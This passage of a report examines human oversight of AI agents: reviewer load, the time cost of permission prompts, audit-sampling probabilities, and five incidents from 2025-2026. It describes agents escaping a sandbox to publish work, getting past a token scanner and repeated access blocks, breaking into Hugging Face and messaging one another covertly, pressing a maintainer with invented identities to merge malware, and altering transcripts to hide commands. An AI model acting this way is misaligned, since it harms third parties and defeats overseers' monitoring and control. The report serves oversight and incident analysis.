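The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer with twice as many changes to read, each larger than before, must either spend much more time on review or read less closely. An approval without comment may still follow a careful reading, just as a click on "allow" may.

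The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, and He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden fall in quality. This is some evidence that bugs did not become more common, but it is very little evidence about leaks, because a password in a commit does not make the program fail and so gives nobody an obvious reason to reverse the change. If the share of commits containing a secret stayed the same, doubling the number of commits would double the number that contain one.

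This was one company with generous access to AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its gains as closer to an upper limit than an average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers merged pull requests at 224 organisations, reports a similar but less pronounced pattern in review. In a typical quarter, the share reviewed by someone other than the author was 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI than for the rest. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how colleagues treat the result. For a group labelled "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% when the analysis followed the same active repositories throughout.

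### How long informed approval takes

Anthropic estimates that permission prompts ask developers for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Take 200, and allow 38.6 seconds for each, the median time in Hossain and colleagues' experiment when the prompt included the full log. The total is

200 × 38.6 seconds = 7,720 seconds, or about 2 hours 9 minutes.

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, according to Anthropic, or four hours a day over a five-day week. Informed approval would take up more than half of that time. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each prompt. At that rate, the same 200 decisions would take 27 minutes, which a busy person might accept.

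The longer figure is probably still too low. A few difficult decisions usually take far longer than the median, so multiplying the median by 200 tends to understate the total. The calculation also ignores the time needed to return to the interrupted work. And the two hours provide only modest safety, since the volunteers who worked at that pace still approved about a third of the unsafe requests.

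### How much a sample finds

A team that can't check everything might audit a random selection of finished sessions. If it audits 5% of them and exactly one session contains a leak, the chance that the audit includes that session is 5%. With ten bad sessions, the chance of including at least one is better:

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The auditor also has to recognise the leak. If s is the share of sessions audited, d the chance that the auditor recognises a bad session on seeing it, and k the number of bad sessions, then

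P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − s × d)ᵏ

With s = 0.05, d = 0.5 and k = 10, this comes to about 22%. A recognition rate of 0.5 may be too high. In Li and colleagues' mail scenario, 9.3% of participants noticed anything wrong after a one-time notice. At that rate, the result would be under 5%.

The formula assumes that each session has the same chance of selection, regardless of which others the team picks, and that recognising one leak is independent of recognising another. Drawing exactly 50 sessions out of 1,000, instead of giving each a 5% chance, breaks the first assumption but changes the 40% by less than one point. The second assumption can matter a great deal, because ten leaks may all come from the same faulty skill or trick, and an auditor who doesn't understand it will miss them all. The table compares leaks recognised independently with leaks recognised or missed together, using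 a recognition rate of one half in both cases. In the last column, the auditor has an even chance of recognising all ten leaks or none.

| Share of sessions audited | Finds a single bad session | Finds at least one of ten, independent | Finds at least one of ten, all of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 22% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 65% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% | 94% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 99.9% | 50% |

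The assumption about how alike the leaks are makes little difference when the sample is small, because the main risk is then picking the wrong sessions, but it determines the result when the sample is large. If all the leaks are alike, auditing every session is hardly better than auditing half, and the team would gain more from a second auditor who looks for different things.

Auditing is also slow. Auditing five per cent of 1,000 sessions means reading 50 of them, or 2,950 log entries at 59 actions per session. At five seconds per entry, that would take about four hours.

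A team is more likely to find a leak if it chooses which sessions to audit. Suppose software reads the logs and finds that 200 of the 1,000 sessions sent something to a destination the team had not used before, and that all ten bad sessions are among them. If the team audits 50 of those 200, and the reviewer again has an independent one-half chance of recognizing each leak audited, the chance of finding at least one rises from 22% to 74% for the same number of sessions. The improvement depends on the filter, which needs a complete log. Most of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey do not appear to keep one. The filter would also miss the invoice file that went to the company's usual auditor.

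## Incidents in 2025 and 2026

An audit takes place after the agent has finished, so the harm it can still prevent depends on how soon somebody notices the leak. Published accounts of five incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how long that takes. Only one, EchoLeak, involved a product in everyday use. The other four happened during tests and research at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and in three of these the agents ran without some of the safeguards that public products have.

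| Incident | What was at stake | What a person could have seen | Who noticed, and how soon | What could still be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Anything the assistant could read | No prompt before the data left | Security researchers, who reported the flaw | Microsoft could fix the flaw but not recall data |
| OpenAI's long-running model, disclosed July 2026 | An unpublished research result | A public pull request | OpenAI, "quickly" | OpenAI could close the request, but others had used the method |
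| AISI's test, July 2026 | An open-source project and its users' computers | Malicious lines in a public pull request | A student, then AISI about three days after the activity began | AISI and GitHub could remove files, but people had read the messages |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Passwords, private code and datasets | Alerts at OpenAI two weeks before the break-in | Hugging Face within five days, OpenAI after nine | The owners could replace passwords but not retrieve every copy |
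| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Non-public files on a statistics website | Repeated blocks, then access, in the agent's log | OpenAI, after almost eight weeks | The government could close the portal to prevent further access |

### Leaks without a prompt

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's emails and documents. Hidden instructions could make Copilot send data out without asking the user for approval, so even an attentive user could not have prevented it. Only Microsoft or a company's controls on outgoing traffic could have blocked it. There is no detection time to measure because EchoLeak was reported as a flaw, with no documented theft.

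An OpenAI research model also published material that its users wanted to keep inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the model was designed to work unattended for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model did so. Its sandbox was supposed to block this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out.

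Nobody attacked the model. The contest's instructions were genuine, but they didn't authorize the model to publish OpenAI's work. A reviewer who saw only the pull request would probably have found it unremarkable, since the contest asks for pull requests. To spot the problem, the reviewer would have needed to know about the instruction to use Slack.

OpenAI closed the request quickly, but it doesn't say how quickly or who noticed. Several participants had already read the request and used the method in their own entries. Six record-setting entries in a row cite it. One of them was by another AI agent, Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest.

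The disclosure seems to have done little harm, and the contest may well have benefited. But a customer list can't be revoked like a key. If the model had published one, closing the request would not have taken it back from people who had already read it.

The same model also got round a scanner that had detected an authentication token. OpenAI paused internal use and added a monitor that follows the whole session, can pause it and alerts the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before. OpenAI gives no counts, but it judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. Someone worried about data exfiltration might consider one of the misses more serious. In that session the model, without a good reason, connected to other machines under its user's name and tried to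 connect to colleagues' machines.

### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

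In the most serious case, the agent mistook a stranger's open-source project for part of the challenge. It submitted a pull request containing malicious code and described it as a fix for a crash. It also invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the pull request.

The maintainer refused the merge after Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on reporting by Reuters. After the warning, the agent altered the code, kept asking for the merge and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. It also used a second account to vouch for the change. According to the summary of the agent's reasoning in AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes and describes, the agent planned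 to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that the support would look independent.

Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, and he told Reuters that the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the request for security reasons.

The maintainer could check some of the agent's claims much more easily than others:

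| What the agent claimed | What the maintainer could check |
|---|---|
| The change fixes a crash | Whether the crash occurs, and whether the added lines have anything to do with it |
| Nothing in the change downloads or runs anything | The added lines, and what they do in an isolated environment |
| The malicious part was left in by accident | Very little, but the code was unsafe to merge either way |
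| A second user had reviewed the code independently | The account's age and history, which could arouse suspicion but not prove independence |

The decision depended on the first two claims, and the maintainer had the evidence for both. Malicious code was a good reason to refuse even if the maintainer believed that both accounts belonged to real people. A count of opinions would have favoured the merge, because the agent controlled two accounts and Demir had one. The maintainer could also take time to decide and had little to lose by turning down a stranger's contribution. A developer waiting for her own agent to finish a task has a much stronger reason to click "allow".

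According to the technical report, an outsider who was suspicious of the code tested it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. On an ordinary computer, the same test could have exposed the tester's files and passwords.

The case shows that people can catch malicious code under pressure to accept it, though the maintainer might not have caught it alone. AISI says the margin between success and failure was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

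The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it separately on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the pull request and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The agent was still running when it argued with Demir, so Demir, a student with no connection to the test, had apparently recognised the code as malicious before AISI knew about it.

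AISI did not monitor the test itself live. Live monitoring might have caught or stopped the agent earlier. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and to notify the users involved. It has found no evidence of real-world harm, but nobody could withdraw the emails the agent had sent to developers under false names.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass a cybersecurity test they were taking. People at OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also copied some private datasets and placed parts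 of them in public repositories.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to the test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | An alert after an internal software service failed, and evidence that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
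| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and stopped the test |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service | Contacted Hugging Face, which had found the same credentials in its own investigation |

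The first of these alerts came two weeks before the break-in. The monitoring tool had worked, and the responders correctly linked the activity to the test. They also found that the agents were leaving messages for one another through the internal service, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. But the responders underestimated what this evidence meant.

Part of the problem was that information did not reach the right people. In late May, an internal team had seen internet access that OpenAI had not allowed and some of the agents' messages. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not know about the message board or its significance. An organisation can therefore have a person review every alert and still miss the pattern if different people handle the alerts and nobody compares them.

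The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it addressed only the weaknesses OpenAI had found. The agents found another and were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also maintains that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but the outside investigators did not check this claim.

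By the time the two companies shared their findings, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. This stopped anyone from using those two again but didn't protect private code that the agents had already downloaded. Outsiders could also have downloaded the public copies before anyone took them down. The agents had encrypted at least one of the private archives before uploading it, which would have made that copy less useful to outsiders.

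### How investigators read 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

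The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. METR describes the transcripts as extremely long. If all three investigators had worked eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had 144 hours, or less than seven minutes per transcript, even without reading any of the 70,000 messages.

The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. Some of their figures depend on software that sorted messages into categories, and they warn that it was especially poor at distinguishing two of the categories. They also made mistakes that more access helped to correct. For example, they first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.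 The broad account is probably sound, since the investigators also read original material and questioned OpenAI's staff, but the counts should be treated as approximate.

Some of the transcripts were also false in places. The agents wrongly believed that the program scoring their test would read the transcripts to see how they reached their answers, so they looked for ways to disguise what they did. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they at least once made the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR saw were small in scale, but the 7% excludes any it failed to recognise.

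This weakens one of the main reasons for preferring an action log to the agent's summary, because a log is independent evidence only if the agent cannot influence what the software records. A reviewer who suspects tampering needs a second record that the agent can't access, such as the network's own list of connections.

METR took no payment apart from the credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. Its review did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the dates of the alerts come from OpenAI alone.

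### From access to notice in 84 days

On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, another internal OpenAI agent got into a website run by Services Australia, an Australian government agency. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the agent got round repeated blocks and reached both public and non-public files.

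ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the portal holds no private data about individuals. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. A breach-notice law that covers only personal data, like the EU's, might therefore not have required a notice.

Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November 2026 show where the time went. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the sequence:

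| Stage | How long it took |
|---|---|
| From the agent's access to OpenAI's internal record of the incident, no later than 12 August | Almost eight weeks |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email's arrival until staff saw it | About 35 hours |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline on 15 September | Four days |

Anyone reading the agent's log on 18 June could presumably have seen the blocks and what followed. But OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs, far too many for people to read. The task itself would not have attracted attention, because looking up public health statistics sounds harmless.

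According to ITPro, OpenAI attributed the 29 days between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". This may explain some of the delay, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a mailbox meant for tips from the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged to him that the company's procedures were not good enough. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, admitted that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes.

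The delay mattered even though the agent took little of value. The portal stayed online for 89 days after the agent got in, and someone else could have used the same weakness in that time. The agency also had to check its logs in September to confirm that the agent had done no more in June than OpenAI said. If the agent passed the files to nobody else, this leak is easier to contain than one on a public page, because OpenAI can still delete its copies.

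### What five cases can establish

These five cases show that data can leave without a prompt, that staff can investigate an alert and let the run continue, and that people can recognize an agent's false identities and refuse its code. They don't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use.

AISI's case comes closest to giving a rate, because the institute published the number of runs. Agents acted without authorisation in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%. If each run used a single model, Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). But the runs were not independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also given some agents the wrong instructions for their task, which made it seem impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

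The Hugging Face numbers are even harder to turn into a rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in that round of tests, and about 700 joined the attack. Those agents were following one another's messages, so they are closer to one event than to 700. In the Medicare case, OpenAI reviewed billions of runs, but calculating a rate would also require the number of incidents it found and the number its search missed.

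All five cases also became public because someone noticed them. AISI's alert went off because its agent used Tor, and sending the same data over an ordinary connection might not have triggered it. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it missed.

The same bias affects the detection times. A leak that nobody has found has no detection time, so it cannot be included in an average. Delays across all leaks are probably longer than those in these accounts, and some leaks will never be found.

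Organisations also decide what to publish and when. On 16 September, OpenAI released a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. Tom's Hardware reported that the Medicare incident did not appear to be among them, although OpenAI had known about it since August. The framework puts cases that affect another organisation on a slower track.

Independent investigations would make cases easier to compare. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants these investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and whether the agents deceived anyone. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so organisations will probably commission one only for serious incidents.

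Successful checks are also likely to go unrecorded. The maintainer's refusal became known because AISI was investigating its own agent. When a maintainer closes a suspicious pull request, usually nobody reports it, and the maintainer may never learn whether a person or an agent sent it.
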